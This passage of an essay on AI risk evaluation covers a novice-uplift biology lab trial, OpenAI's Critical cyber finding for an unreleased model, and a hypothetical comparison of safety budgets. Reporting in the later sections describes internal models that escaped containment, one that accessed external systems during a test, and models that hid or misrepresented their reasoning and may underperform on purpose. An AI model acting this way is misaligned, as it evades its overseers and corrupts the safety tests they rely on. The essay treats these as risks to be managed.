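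Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI would also help in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Participants could then attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus, and had to work out which methods and materials to use.

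The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The table sets some of the results beside those of the benchmark study:

| Study and measure | Internet only | With AI |
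|---|---|---|
| Benchmark study: Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Benchmark study: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Laboratory trial: completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory trial: completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks, so the small difference between them means very little. The AI group's higher success rate at growing cells is more suggestive, but it could still be due to chance (P = 0.059). The gap was larger among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

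Participants with AI generally got further even when they did not finish. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants with AI than without it reached the step. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely.

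The participants' experience helps explain the gap between the two studies. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to choose for one of the tasks, and novices would have found the errors hard to spot. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely as those without it to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

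However, the trial was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The participants were also beginners using models from mid-2025. People with laboratory training might recognise the models' mistakes and benefit more, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The researchers caution against using the result to estimate worst-case risk.

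These limits matter for how companies set their thresholds. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices, which is a form of usefulness, but mostly measures it by testing the model alone. Such tests are much cheaper than an eight-week trial and can reveal danger earlier. If a model scores poorly after thorough elicitation, it is unlikely to help a novice much. If it scores well, a trial with people can show whether it still helps in a real laboratory, and which safeguards would justify the burden they place on legitimate researchers.

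The gap may be much smaller in cybersecurity, since an agent can write and run code without relying on a person to carry out the work. A test in which the model breaks into a realistic system is close to the harmful act itself.

### Models that never become products

A model can also cause harm before the public can use it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, after more tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had to manage this capability whether or not it sold the model.

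Some internal models may never reach customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was heavily using a model it had no plans to release for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use. Such a model may never appear in a ranking of products, yet it can write software that the company depends on. If developers train later models on its output, its faults could also spread to models that the public uses.

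In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills wrote that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Mills also linked unreleased models to serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

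Most of these sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their descriptions of the models. But OpenAI had acknowledged in August that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test. According to eWeek, the company then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved its safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic's responsibility begins in training.

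Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. This makes tests of any version less reliable, because a model might score low by deliberately underperforming. Under the EU code, companies should minimise this possibility, but allowing more attempts isn't enough, since a model that deliberately underperforms once may do so every time.

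Safety decisions therefore need to begin during training, before there is a product to assess. OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The EU code also calls for lighter tests at chosen points during development, but it requires a full risk assessment mainly when a company places a model on the market.

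A model can count as placed on the market before its public release. Under the Commission's FAQ, this happens if a company uses the model in internal processes essential to providing a product or service. It is less clear whether that covers a model that writes code and training data for other models, and the answer could determine when the full assessment is due.

### Two models and two safety budgets

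Suppose two companies have each built a model, and each asks where to spend its safety budget. Model A does very well on benchmarks, but its product is slow and awkward and few people use it. Model B has modest scores but a pleasant, fast and popular product. Both companies have tested the strongest versions they could make on a dangerous hacking task. The figures are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
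|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt at the hacking task | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Daily users | 2,000 | 50 million |
| Seriously harmful answers, if each user asks 10 questions a day and 1 answer in 100,000 is seriously harmful | One every five days | 5,000 a day |

For Model A, the company should spend most of its money on preventing theft of the weights, restricting and monitoring what the model can do inside the company, and testing it again after each round of training. It should also pay for realistic trials to find out whether the high scores lead to real attacks. Even with few customers, the company should not delay this work, because one thief or one badly contained agent would be enough to cause serious harm. Spending heavily on a friendlier tone or fewer everyday mistakes would do little to reduce the main danger.

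For Model B, most of the money should go towards reducing harmful answers in ordinary use. The company could study what happens to users over weeks or months, test for flattery and false confidence, and set up a quick way to report and correct failures. Halving the rate of harmful answers would prevent 2,500 a day in Model B, compared with one every ten days in Model A. While Model B's dangerous capabilities remain this low, it does not need Model A's level of security.

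A funder who judged risk by popularity would give nearly all the money to Model B and leave Model A poorly guarded, while one who looked only at benchmarks would favor Model A and neglect the thousands of harmful answers Model B gives each day. Model A's company would also benefit most from research on better containment, and Model B's from research on better ways to measure long-term effects on users.

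Model B's company has to keep checking for dangerous capabilities. If it had tested only the polite public version, the 0.01% success rate might reflect refusals, and the company would have based its budget on the wrong number. If it later put the model through another large round of reinforcement learning, the rate could rise from 0.01% to 10% while the product looked much the same to users. The company would then need Model A's security as well as its existing work on everyday harm, and that security should be in place before the new training begins.
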